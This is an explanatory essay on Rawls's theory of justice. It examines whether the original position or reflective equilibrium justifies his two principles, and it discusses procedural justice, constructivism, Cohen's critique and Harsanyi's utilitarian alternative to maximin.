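# Does the Original Position Justify Principles, or Does Reflective Equilibrium?

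## What are the original position and reflective equilibrium, and how did Rawls join them?

The original position is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) devised to work out which principles of justice should govern a society's main institutions. A person who uses it imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Reflective equilibrium, a term Rawls also introduced, is a way of reasoning about morality in which a person adjusts general principles and existing moral judgments to each other until they agree. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) used both to defend the same two principles. It is hard to say whether the original position or reflective equilibrium justifies those principles, partly because of how he combined them.

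### The original position and the two principles

Rawls's subject is the "basic structure" of society, meaning its political constitution and main economic and social arrangements. People gain from cooperating, but each prefers a larger share of the gains to a smaller one, so a society needs principles for dividing them. To find these principles, Rawls revives the idea of a social contract, but he imagines people agreeing on principles of justice rather than agreeing to set up a government, as Locke did. He says this agreement is purely hypothetical.

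The people choosing principles, whom Rawls calls the parties, are behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, intelligence, strength, attitude to risk or generation. They also do not know their conception of the good, meaning the aims and commitments, including religious ones, that they live by. They do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. Rawls uses an example to explain why he restricts their knowledge. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, while a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. Neither man would have a reason to make his proposal if he did not know what he owned.

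Because the parties do not know their own aims, Rawls gives them another basis for choosing. They assume that they will want more rather than less of certain primary goods, chiefly rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person's plan of life, and each tries to secure as much of these as he can. The parties take no interest in one another's interests and feel no envy. Scanlon (2020), in *Some Main Points in Rawls' Theory of Justice*, notes that they do not argue about morality at all and explains why their choice should still bear on fairness. On his reading, principles are an appropriate standard of fairness if people with no reason to favour either side of a society's main conflicts would choose them. The moral content lies in the situation, so the parties themselves can be self-regarding.

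The parties choose from a short list that includes Rawls's own two principles, two forms of utilitarianism (which judges a society by the total or average satisfaction of its members) and several mixtures. They have to agree unanimously, but because nothing they know distinguishes one of them from another, whatever convinces one convinces all. For the same reason, Rawls doesn't need to imagine a meeting. A real person can enter the original position at any time just by arguing for principles without using any reason that depends on the excluded knowledge.

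Rawls argues that the parties would choose these two principles:

- Everyone has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can enjoy together. The liberties include the vote, freedom of speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest.
- Social and economic inequalities must meet two requirements. The better positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects whatever their class. And the inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, a requirement he names the difference principle.

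The principles come in a strict order, so a society may not trade basic liberties for wealth, and it may not trade fair opportunity for gains to the worst off. In brief, Rawls argues against utilitarianism that a person protecting his own interests has no reason to accept a lasting loss to increase the sum of everyone's satisfaction. This argument is open to dispute, and the economist John Harsanyi used a similar restriction on information to reach a utilitarian theory.

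### Considered judgments and the search for equilibrium

The other half of the theory starts from considered judgments, which are only some of the moral judgments that people already make. Rawls counts a judgment as considered only if the person making it has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains these conditions as meaning that the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls also sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly or without confidence.

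Suppose a woman knows how a racially segregated school system works, has no child in it, is under no pressure, and concludes without hesitation that the system is unjust. Her conclusion counts as a considered judgment. The wealthy man's verdict on welfare taxes does not count, however sure of it he is, because he stands to gain from it. A calm and disinterested citizen's suspicion that top salaries are too high does not count either, because he has misgivings about it. The wealthy man's case illustrates both the veil and the conditions on considered judgment because both guard against self-interest, the veil among imagined choosers and the conditions among real people.

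In a 1974 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls allows for considered judgments at every level of generality, from judgments about single institutions to abstract conditions on what a moral theory may look like. Both "slavery is unjust" and "nobody should profit from the luck of birth when people choose principles" can be considered judgments.

Even considered judgments can be mistaken, and they can conflict with an attractive principle. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had met the same difficulty in trying to justify induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and he took deductive logic as his model. People defend a particular inference by citing a valid rule, and they defend the rule by citing inferences they accept. The encyclopedia article *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)* quotes his admission in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that this is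 a circle, which he calls virtuous. When a rule and an inference conflict, either can be revised. A logician whose rule lets her conclude from "all unicorns have horns" that some unicorns exist will change the rule. A gambler who thinks that heads is due after five tails should keep the rules of probability and drop the inference.

Rawls cites Goodman in a footnote to the sentence that introduces the term "reflective equilibrium", and remarks that mutual adjustment is not peculiar to moral philosophy. But he had not simply borrowed the idea. Four years before Goodman's book, Rawls (1951) had asked in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between competing interests, and whether rational inquiry can establish that the procedure is reasonable. The article came out of his 1950 doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia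 of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, and it relied on the considered judgments of competent judges. *A Theory of Justice* follows the article's general point of view. Rawls was therefore appealing to considered judgments before he introduced the veil of ignorance.

In Rawls's mature method, a person looks for principles which, if he applied them conscientiously and knew the facts, would lead him to the considered judgments he already makes. Rawls compares this to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar, since speakers recognise a well-formed sentence long before anyone can state the rules they are following. But someone who sees the principles behind his moral judgments may decide to change some of the judgments, particularly if he can explain how he went wrong. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which principles and considered judgments agree after the person has revised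 each in light of the other, and philosophers also use the name for the method of seeking that state. The equilibrium is narrow if he has fitted principles to his initial judgments with only minor corrections, and wide if he has also weighed rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background theories. Rawls thinks moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, and he doubts that anyone can ever fully reach it.

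### Working from both ends

Rawls joins the two ideas in Section 4 of *A Theory of Justice*. He begins by claiming that one conception of justice is more reasonable than another if rational persons in the initial situation would choose its principles over the other's, and so the question of justification "is settled by working out a problem of deliberation". Taken alone, this would mean that there is nothing left to justify once we know what the parties would choose.

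Within a page, Rawls complicates the claim. A problem of choice has a definite answer only if we know what the choosers believe and want, which options they have and how they make decisions. If any of these changes, the parties may choose different principles. In section 20 Rawls conjectures that for each traditional conception of justice, including utilitarianism, there is some initial situation in which the parties would prefer it. So a principle is not justified merely because people would agree to it in *some* imaginary contract. Rawls reserves the name "original position" for the philosophically most favoured description of the initial situation. That description needs its own justification, and he argues for it from two directions.

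Rawls begins with widely shared conditions on fair choice. No one should gain or lose through natural fortune or social circumstance in the choice of principles, and no one should be able to tailor principles to his own case. Everyone should have the same right to make proposals and give reasons. Rawls wants each condition to be plausible by itself, and he doesn't mind if some look trivial, because he hopes that weak conditions will together have strong consequences. Ideally they would single out one set of principles, but he will be satisfied if they rank the main traditional conceptions of justice.

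Rawls then tests the description by its results, asking whether the principles the parties would choose lead us to the judgments about society that we already make with the greatest confidence, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He calls these convictions provisional fixed points. He presumes that any conception of justice must fit them, but they remain open to revision. He finds our judgments about the distribution of wealth and authority much less certain, and he looks to the principles for guidance there.

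Rawls says he will not work through the back-and-forth between these two tests. Religious intolerance, which he takes up again in section 33, is a convenient small case for trying it out.

1. Start with a weak description. The parties are equals who want to advance their own aims, and the veil conceals their wealth and talents but not their religion.
2. Work out what they would choose. A party who knows that he belongs to the dominant faith has reason to hold out for a rule that lets it suppress the others, and members of small sects have reason to refuse. Either they fail to agree or their agreement reflects who can hold out longest.
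3. Compare this with the fixed point. A theory that leaves persecution open to bargaining conflicts with the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust.
4. Decide what to revise. One could give up the conviction, but few people would. One could also change the description, and there is a reason to do so which has nothing to do with the unwelcome result: a man's religion is no better a ground for slanting principles in his favour than his wealth is. So the veil now covers conceptions of the good.
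5. Work out the choice again. The parties know that they may have religious or moral obligations, but not what these are or whether a majority shares them. Rawls argues that they cannot take chances. Even if each were more likely than not to belong to the majority, to gamble on it would show that one did not take one's convictions seriously. They also reject the principle of utility, which would allow restrictions on their freedom whenever these produced a greater net balance of satisfaction. They choose equal liberty of conscience, and the result fits the fixed point.

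People can also revise their judgments to fit a principle. A man might condemn religious persecution but see no harm in reserving public office for members of an established church. As Rawls develops it, equal liberty of conscience forbids the state to favour any religion or to attach penalties or legal disabilities to belonging to one. The principle accounts for the man's firm judgment about persecution but conflicts with his less firm one about public office. If he can find nothing wrong with the conditions from which the principle follows, he has grounds to change his mind about public office. Once he has done so and no other conflict remains, he has reached reflective equilibrium, though a new case or a new doubt about the conditions of choice can upset it.

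The case is easy in one respect, because at the fourth step the conviction about intolerance and the idea of fair choice both favoured a thicker veil. Rawls has no rule for deciding which should give way when the two conflict. He says only that we sometimes alter the conditions and sometimes withdraw our judgments, and he assumes that we shall eventually find a description that satisfies both.

### "Settled, as far as it can be"

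Near the end of section 4, Rawls asks why anyone should take an interest in an agreement that nobody ever made. He answers that we do in fact accept the conditions built into the description of the original position, or that philosophical reflection could perhaps persuade us to accept them. He then calls the original position an "expository device" that sums up these conditions and helps us extract their consequences. He also calls it an "intuitive notion that suggests its own elaboration", meaning that using it leads us to define more clearly the standpoint from which to interpret moral relationships.

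The two roles are compatible, but one requires more of the device. An expository device need only make an argument easier to follow, as a diagram can for a geometrical proof, without adding to its premises. If the notion also suggests its own elaboration, it contributes something more, because thinking in terms of a fair agreement may lead people to conditions they would not have listed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as a device for both discovery and justification. On that account, if the premises correctly represent our deepest moral convictions, we are committed to the principles that follow, whether or not we welcome them.

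Rawls is more guarded in section 20 than at the opening of section 4. He would like the argument from the original position to be strictly deductive, a kind of "moral geometry", and concedes that his own falls far short. Even a perfect deduction would not be enough. The question of justification is now "settled, as far as it can be", by showing that one description of the initial situation both best expresses the conditions that people widely think reasonable and leads to principles that characterise our considered judgments in reflective equilibrium. Unless a description does both, the contract is merely a method of analysis. It lets us compare theories by writing down the initial situation each would need, which exposes their assumptions but gives us no reason to accept one of them.

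The two sections can be read as consistent. The parties' choice determines which principles follow from a given description of the original position, and the test from both ends determines which description to use. But this leaves open how much each end contributes, and the text supports opposite answers. Rawls says he wants a fair procedure, so that any principles the parties agree to will be just, which he calls pure procedural justice. This suggests that the justification comes from the conditions of choice, and that our convictions about intolerance check whether we have described those conditions well. Yet in section 33, before the parties have begun to reason about equal liberty of conscience, he calls it a settled question. And in section 24 he writes, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He warns in the next sentence that knowledge of particulars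 would let arbitrary contingencies bias the outcome, so perhaps "desired" means only "unbiased", though a suspicious reader will take the desired solution to be the two principles.

Rawls allows for both directions of support in the last section of the book. He argues that a proof alone is not a justification, because it only displays logical relations between propositions. A proof becomes a justification when people already share its starting points, or when they find its conclusions so compelling that they accept the premises. In the first case the description of the original position supports the principles, and in the second our convictions about justice support the description.

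The conditions on fair choice are themselves considered judgments of an abstract kind, so calling one side "procedure" and the other "judgment" will not settle the dispute. The two camps disagree about whether those abstract judgments have any weight of their own. Defenders of the veil think they do, and that they can support principles people would otherwise doubt and overturn convictions they would otherwise keep. Critics think we accept the conditions only insofar as they lead to the right verdicts on slavery and persecution, and that we were sure of those verdicts before anyone had described a veil.

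## Can a choice behind the veil justify principles by itself?

If the choice behind the veil could justify principles by itself, they would be just because the parties chose them, and we would not need to compare them with our convictions about slavery or persecution. Rawls comes close to saying this in several places, on different grounds. In *A Theory of Justice* he appeals to both the fairness of the procedure and the rationality of the choosers. In his 1980 lectures he appeals to an idea he takes from Kant, that free and equal persons can be the source of the principles that bind them.

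### Cakes, trials and bets

The appeal to fairness relies on examples in section 14 of Rawls's book. Suppose several people want to divide a cake equally. They can have one person cut it and take the last piece. He will get the smallest piece if he cuts unevenly, so he will cut it evenly. Everyone knows beforehand what a fair division is, and the procedure is certain to produce it. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial also has a standard that does not depend on the procedure, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result, so a court that follows its rules scrupulously may still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

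Gambling has no such standard. Nobody can say in advance how much money each person ought to have after a series of fair bets. Whatever distribution results is fair, or at least not unfair, as long as the bets had zero expected gain, everyone bet voluntarily and nobody cheated. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, because the fairness of the outcome comes entirely from the procedure.

In section 20 Rawls claims that his theory, justice as fairness, can use the idea of pure procedural justice "from the beginning". The parties are equals, and neither accidents of birth nor bargaining power affects the result, so whatever they agree to is fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fairness of the situation transfers to the principles, and then to the laws and institutions that the principles require. This would be a considerable advantage, because people who disagree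 about how to share wealth have no agreed standard for the outcome but may still agree on a fair way to choose one. A utilitarian has less use for the idea because he already has a standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction. He judges institutions by how well they meet it, as we judge trials by how reliably they reach the right verdict.

The choice behind the veil is purely hypothetical, which is an obvious difficulty for the claim that it can justify principles by itself. In section 14 Rawls says that a fair procedure makes its result fair "only when it is actually carried out". Almost any distribution of money could have come about through fair bets, so if a merely possible series of bets were enough, a thief could defend his gains by saying he might have won them. Rawls is discussing incomes in a society whose just institutions really operate, so his condition is met there, but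 the original position does not meet it.

A defender of Rawls can answer that gambling differs from the original position. A bet can end in many ways, so we have to know how it actually ended. Rawls hopes to show that only one choice is consistent with the full description of the original position. If he is right, we can discover the result by reasoning alone. This is a good answer, but a gambler who loses has no complaint partly because he agreed to play, and nobody has agreed to anything in the original position. A hypothetical contract does not bind anyone, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out. The procedure therefore contributes only an argument that certain conditions of choice lead to certain principles, and the force of that argument depends on why we should accept the conditions.

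### Why check a result that is right by definition?

Rawls tests the original position by its results, and he is prepared to alter it if they conflict with a fixed point. Gamblers, by contrast, do not look at the final distribution of cash to decide whether fair bets were the right way to reach it. The original position therefore looks more like the cutting of the cake, because we already know part of the answer and design a procedure that will deliver it.

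Rawls's reply depends on separating three points of view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* takes from his *Political Liberalism* (1993). The first is that of the parties, who have no standard of justice beyond what they choose, so for them the procedure is final. The second is that of citizens in a well-ordered society, meaning one whose members all accept the same principles of justice and know that its institutions satisfy them. These citizens appeal to the chosen principles when they justify their institutions to one another. The third is that of "you and me", who are considering whether to accept the theory at all. We are still deciding whether this is the right procedure, and we have to assess justice as fairness in reflective equilibrium, as we would any other conception.

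A military draft shows how a procedure can be final for some people and open to revision by others. Suppose a country drafts soldiers by lottery. A man who is drafted cannot show that the draw was unjust by pointing out that his neighbour wasn't. But if the lottery takes both parents of small children, citizens may decide that it should have exempted one of them. They are then revising the procedure because of its result, even though they have no independent standard for whom it should have picked. Rawls leaves room for this in section 14, where he treats the result of a well-designed social system as just only if it falls "within a certain range".

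So Rawls can call the procedure pure and also test it without contradicting himself. But his answer limits how far pure procedural justice can justify the principles chosen behind the veil. The choice is final only for the parties, who are hypothetical. For us, its authority depends on how much reason we have to accept the description of the original position. It can still carry some weight on questions where we have no settled convictions. If a woman is confident that the conditions of choice are fair but unsure how a society should divide its wealth, the parties' choice gives her a new reason to favour one division.

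### Principles as theorems about rational choice

One might try to make the argument independent of our convictions by removing all moral premises. In section 3 Rawls describes the theory of justice as a part, "perhaps the most significant part", of the theory of rational choice, which studies how people can best achieve their aims. On this reading, we start from a description of the choosers and deduce which principles they would choose, much as we would prove a theorem. The choosers want primary goods for themselves, so we do not have to assume that they care about justice. If the deduction worked, it might give someone without moral convictions a reason to accept the principles.

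The philosopher Véronique Munoz-Dardé writes in Revista IDEES that the dominant misreading of Rawls takes the choice behind the veil to justify principles by itself, although she thinks his own equivocation encouraged this reading. Her example of a pure version is a 2017 article by Lara Buchak, which treats the original position as a choice between gambles. To a person behind the veil, each possible society is a gamble whose outcomes are the social places she might occupy. A society with nine rich members and one poor one is a gamble with nine ways to be rich and one way to be poor. Which society is just then depends on which gamble a rational person would take. Philosophers and economists disagree about the answer. One proposal is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

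Even if they agreed, the theorem would not justify the principles by itself. Suppose the wealthy man who opposes taxes for welfare would have chosen the difference principle if he had not known that he was wealthy. Since he does know, and if he cares only about his own interests, it may be rational for him to go on opposing the taxes even if he accepts the theorem. To give him a reason to care about the theorem, someone has to persuade him that his wealth is irrelevant to what is just, and that is a moral claim.

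Rawls makes a related point in section 20 when he compares his method with the theory of prices. A market is in equilibrium when no trader has an incentive to act differently, but an equilibrium need not be just, since a balance of hatred and hostility can also be stable. Whether an equilibrium is morally acceptable depends on the circumstances that produced it, so Rawls builds into the original position conditions that people think reasonable for a choice of principles. Economists leave such conditions out because they want to explain what traders actually do.

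Rawls later withdrew his description of the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice. In a passage from *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that Munoz-Dardé quotes, he calls it "simply a mistake". He says that his account of the parties uses the theory of rational choice, but only within a conception that aims at *reasonable* principles, and that he does not try to derive those principles from rationality alone. Munoz-Dardé accepts that Rawls must therefore give up the hope of getting the substance of politics out of purely formal constraints, but she thinks he gains more than he loses, because he can concentrate on finding terms of cooperation that people can justify to one another.

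The change also affects the order of explanation. Scanlon, whom Munoz-Dardé quotes, asks why the self-interested person behind the veil accepts a principle. He may accept it because he judges that he could not reasonably reject it whatever position he turned out to occupy. Or the principle may be acceptable to people in every position only because a single self-interested person would choose it. The rational-choice reading requires the second answer. Once Rawls gives up that reading, he seems committed to something closer to the first, with self-interested choice as a way of working out what no one could reasonably reject.

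### Principles as constructions

In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (the Dewey Lectures), Rawls (1980) openly builds morality into the procedure. Constructivists hold that a judgment about justice is justified "precisely because it resulted from a suitably structured deliberative process" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Constructivism*). Rawls contrasts this with rational intuitionism, which he attributes to Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, among others, and which holds that moral principles are true of a moral order that exists whatever anyone thinks. An intuitionist could still use the original position, but as a court uses a trial, to find out what is already the case. As a constructivist, Rawls denies that the parties are impartial observers with a clear view of the moral facts, and says that there are no such facts apart from the procedure as a whole (quoted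 in Jezzi, 2016, *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*).

The construction starts from ideals of the person and of a well-ordered society. Free and equal persons have what Rawls calls two moral powers. They have a sense of justice, which enables them to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them, and they can form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. The original position turns these ideals into a problem of choice:

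- The parties all have the same standing, which represents the equality of persons.
- They try to secure their own good, which represents what Rawls calls the rational.
- They do so under the veil and the other constraints, which represent the reasonable, or a willingness to cooperate on fair terms.

Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, emphasises that "the Reasonable frames the Rational", a phrase he quotes from Rawls's lectures. The parties in the original position are merely rational, so the constraints on their choice come from outside, but citizens of a well-ordered society have a sense of justice and would impose the same constraints on themselves. Principles chosen under these constraints are therefore, in Kant's sense, ones that free and equal persons give to themselves.

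Constructivists think that principles can turn some facts into reasons of justice, and that the principles themselves depend on a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) compares this to speed limits. Before a council sets a limit, the fact that a driver is doing 35 miles an hour may be no reason for her to slow down. Afterwards it is one, and most motorists accept this because of who made the rule and not just because the rule is sensible. The comparison is imperfect, according to the entry, because legal reasons depend far more on what legislators have actually done. The original position differs from a real series of bets in the same way, since the choice made in it is hypothetical.

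Rawls qualifies the doctrine even in the lectures. As Jezzi records, he would rather call the principles "most reasonable for us" than true, given how we conceive of ourselves as free and equal members of a democratic society, and he says he is explaining Kantian constructivism, not defending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1980 that there are no reasons of justice apart from the procedure. By 1993, in *Political Liberalism*, he claims only that a judgment is correct because it issues from the procedure, correctly formulated and followed. He neither affirms nor denies an independent moral order, because citizens disagree about such matters and he wants principles that all reasonable citizens can accept.

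In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls also concedes that a constructivist does not construct everything, because he needs some material to begin with. He constructs the principles of justice, but the procedure is "simply laid out" from conceptions of society and the person, the principles of practical reason and the public role of a conception of justice. The parties' choice therefore cannot explain why anyone should regard persons as free and equal.

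Bird-Pollan thinks this leaves a gap in the theory. Kant tried to prove that every rational agent is committed to respecting others. Rawls declines to attempt the proof, and so, on Bird-Pollan's account, he has no answer to an egoist who admits that he should take effective means to his ends but sees no reason to go further. He also fails to show that we share the ideal he starts from. Rawls's later work suggests the reply that he finds the ideal in the public culture of democratic societies and is addressing people who already think of themselves as free and equal citizens. With this reply, Rawls gives up on answering the egoist, perhaps sensibly, and his construction has no force for anyone who rejects the ideal.

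### Coherence and moral truth

The philosopher David Brink argued in the late 1980s that reflective equilibrium does not imply constructivism, the view that there are no moral facts beyond the results of our reasoning, even though it justifies principles by making our judgments coherent and never by inspecting the moral facts. Coherence is a method for justifying beliefs, while constructivism is a theory about what makes moral beliefs true, and one can accept either without the other. A historian who compares letters, chronicles and tax records until they fit together relies on coherence, but she doesn't suppose that her account made the past what it was. A moral realist, who believes in moral facts that do not depend on our reasoning, can likewise treat the coherence of her considered judgments as evidence.

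Rawls can grant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says he regards reflective equilibrium as common ground among many theories, including some outside morality, and offers constructivism mainly to explain what makes institutions just. Its *Notes to Constructivism in Political Philosophy* add that Brink takes constructivism to explain the point of seeking reflective equilibrium, but Rawls doesn't understand constructivism that way. Brink's argument therefore removes one tempting reason to believe Rawls's constructivism without refuting it. Even if Rawls's principles fitted all our considered judgments perfectly, we could not infer that the parties' choice had made them correct. Someone could accept both principles because they fit and still think that the parties have nothing to do with their correctness.

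So a constructivist needs some other reason to think that a procedure can make principles correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one based on the role Rawls assigns to principles of justice, which is to let citizens justify their institutions to one another by reasons that everyone recognises. If how well principles can fill this role helps determine which ones are correct, it makes sense to imagine something like legislators, who choose principles partly by asking how they would work in practice.

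### What the choice presupposes

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen rejects this reasoning in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). In his view, the good effects of accepting a principle do not bear on whether it correctly states what justice is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his objection with a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, that the advantages of believing in God are not evidence that God exists. Cohen also makes a more general argument against Rawls, who lets the parties know how people and economies behave and says that the principles of justice depend partly on this knowledge. Cohen replies that a fact can support a principle only because of a further principle that explains why the fact matters and would hold even if the fact did not.

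Cohen's dispute with Rawls about high pay is an example. Rawls applies the difference principle to institutions, and so allows talented people to hold out for higher salaries. Cohen thinks the principle should also govern their own decisions about work and pay. One defence of Rawls is that nobody can easily verify whether, say, a surgeon is asking for more than this stricter principle allows, so it cannot serve as a public standard. Cohen would then argue as follows.

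1. People cannot easily verify whether others are obeying the stricter principle. This is a fact about human beings.
2. The fact counts against the stricter principle only if people ought to be able to verify that others are complying with principles of justice.
3. That requirement does not depend on the fact. It could hold just as well among mind-readers, who would have no trouble in checking on the surgeon.
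4. If the requirement rests on some other fact, for instance that people resent rules they cannot check, we can ask why *that* fact matters. Cohen thinks the questions must end with a principle that rests on no facts at all.

For a constructivist, the last principle would be something like "adopt the principles that free and equal persons would choose under fair conditions." This principle cannot come from the parties' choice, because their choice has authority for us only if we already accept the principle.

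According to the encyclopedia, most of Cohen's critics either say that constructivists never denied that there are principles that do not depend on facts, or argue that constructivists can accept such principles without giving up anything important. On one version of this reply, Rawls uses "first principle" to mean a principle that specifies what makes institutions just and so gives people reasons to act. The difference principle is a first principle in this sense, but the instruction to reason from the original position is not, because it only tells us how to find first principles. Rawls can therefore hold that every first principle of justice depends on facts and also accept a higher principle that does not.

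Constructivists answer the complaint about good effects by saying that Cohen and Rawls use the word "justice" differently. For Cohen, justice is a value realized when everyone gets their due, whether or not anyone could bring this about. For Rawls, principles of justice are standards for how people deal with one another, and he says early in *A Theory of Justice* that a conception of justice must also help with coordination, efficiency and stability.

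These replies are a fair defence of Rawls's consistency. But they do not show that the parties' choice can justify principles by itself, because according to the first reply, their choice justifies nothing unless we already accept a principle they did not choose. Rawls had conceded much the same when he said that the procedure is laid out and not constructed.

The choice may still contribute to the justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the rules of inference in a formal proof. The axioms supply the reasons for the theorem, but the rules contribute too, since nobody could derive the theorem from the axioms without them. Similarly, the choice behind the veil can pass on support from the ideal of free and equal persons to principles that nobody could infer directly from that ideal.

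Someone who believes that a few people are born to rule could agree that the parties would choose equal liberty and still have no reason to change his mind. But a democrat who accepts the ideal of treating people as free and equal, and thinks that the original position represents it accurately, has a reason to accept whatever the parties would choose, including a principle she dislikes. To reject that principle, she has to find a mistake in the reasoning or change her mind about what the ideal means. How often she faces that choice depends on how fully the ideal determines how the original position should be described, and people who share the ideal can describe it in more than one way.

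## How much does the veil settle before our judgments are consulted?

Rawls acknowledges that what the parties choose depends on their aims and how they make decisions, as well as on what they know. The veil of ignorance restricts only their knowledge. People who do not know who they will be can respond to that uncertainty in several ways, and the veil does not determine which one they choose.

### Three schemes and one veil

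Suppose the parties must choose one of three economic schemes for a society with three groups of equal size. The schemes provide the same liberties and opportunities and differ only in incomes. The parties know the figures below but not which group they belong to.

| Scheme | Incomes of the three groups | Worst income | Average income | Average logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 45 | 3.80 |
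| B | 30, 60, 90 | 30 | 60 | 4.00 |
| C | 10, 80, 120 | 10 | 70 | 3.82 |

A party who follows maximin looks only at the worst incomes and chooses A. A party who thinks she is equally likely to be in any group and wants the highest expected income chooses C. Another party also assumes equal odds but thinks extra income matters less to people the more they have. If she uses the logarithm of income, which treats a rise from 10 to 20 as being as important as a rise from 60 to 120, she chooses B. Someone who wants the highest average, provided that nobody receives less than 25, also chooses B. He would choose C if he set the floor at 5, and A if he set it at 35.

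All of these choosers are equally ignorant of their own places, and none can slant the choice in his own favour. *Original position arguments* (De Coninck and Van De Putte 2024) generalises this result. It represents a social choice by listing how well off each person would be under each option in each possible state of the world. It then puts a chooser behind the veil by adding every way of reassigning people to places, so that she has to consider occupying each one. This construction yields a version of the difference principle if she uses maximin, and the principle of average expected utility if she treats all the possibilities as equally likely and maximises expected utility.

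De Coninck and Van De Putte also prove that the veil rules some principles out. Roughly, an original position argument can support a rule for social choice if and only if the rule does not depend on which individual gets what, or in which circumstances. A rule that gives extra weight to the welfare of nobles fails this test, but so do some rules that many people consider fair. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, Ann and Ben. It could give the dose to Ann, or it could toss a coin. Many people would prefer the coin because it gives Ben a chance. But a chooser who might turn out to be either patient has a one-in-two chance of getting the dose under either policy, so she has no reason to prefer one. The two authors note that one can use their results against such rules, against Rawls's account of fair procedure, or in favour of a richer model of choice.

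So the veil excludes principles that favour particular people and, on this model, some that give weight to how chances are spread among people. But A, B and C are all still available.

### Harsanyi's equal chances

John Harsanyi used a choice of this kind to support utilitarianism in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls first published the idea. Harsanyi (1975) restates the argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, as part of a reply to *A Theory of Justice*. He calls a preference based on a person's own interests merely personal. In his view, a person makes a moral judgment when he chooses between social systems as if he did not know what his position would be in either.

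Harsanyi makes this idea precise as follows.

1. Society has *n* members. Write *u*ᵢ(*x*) for the utility of member *i* under social system *x*, meaning how well *x* satisfies that member's own preferences.
2. The chooser assumes that he has the same probability, 1/*n*, of taking each member's place. He would take on that member's tastes as well as his circumstances.
3. A rational person facing uncertainty maximises expected utility. He multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.
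4. The chooser's expected utility under *x* is therefore (1/*n*)*u*₁(*x*) + (1/*n*)*u*₂(*x*) + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ(*x*), or (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*).

This is the average utility of the members of society, so he chooses the system in which average utility is highest.

Since Harsanyi averages utilities and not incomes, we cannot yet tell from his argument which of the three schemes to choose. The choice is C if utility rises in proportion to income, and B if it rises with the logarithm of income. To find out how utility depends on income, Harsanyi uses John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method of inferring people's utilities from the risks they are willing to take. Someone whose utility is logarithmic, for instance, is indifferent between a certain income of 60 and an even chance of 30 or 120.

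Rawls objects that such choices mainly reveal people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that they reveal how important things are to people. A man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 presumably needs the large sum badly and will hardly miss the small one. That explanation is plausible for him, but two people may want a university education equally and differ only in their willingness to take risks. It isn't clear how the method would avoid attributing a stronger desire to the one more willing to take them.

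Harsanyi also has to compare one person's utility with another's. He argues that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biological inheritance and life history, I would presumably have your utility function too. He admits that our actual comparisons are often wrong, but points out that we make them whenever we decide which friend needs our time more urgently.

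Much of Harsanyi's argument depends on the equal odds. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage from his 1955 paper in which he claims to reach the average of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates". The word "additional" matters because he has already defined an impersonal preference as one based on an equal chance of being anybody. In 1975 he justifies the equal chance by the principle of indifference, according to which a person with no reason to think one possibility likelier than another should treat them as equally likely. He adds in a footnote that one may instead regard the equal chance as expressing a "purely moral principle", that we must give the same initial weight to the interests of every member of society. Unlike the principle of indifference, which is about what an ignorant person should believe, this moral principle would apply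 just as much to someone who knew exactly who he was.

### Why Rawls refuses the parties probabilities

Rawls agrees that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties had to use probabilities without evidence, but he denies that they should use any in that case. His parties don't know particular facts about their society, including how many people occupy each social position, so the table of three schemes contains more information than he would allow them.

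According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls thinks three conditions make it rational to use maximin:

- The chooser has no basis, or only a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
- The option that maximin recommends guarantees her something she can live with, and she cares relatively little about gaining more than that.
- The other options could leave her with something she could not accept.

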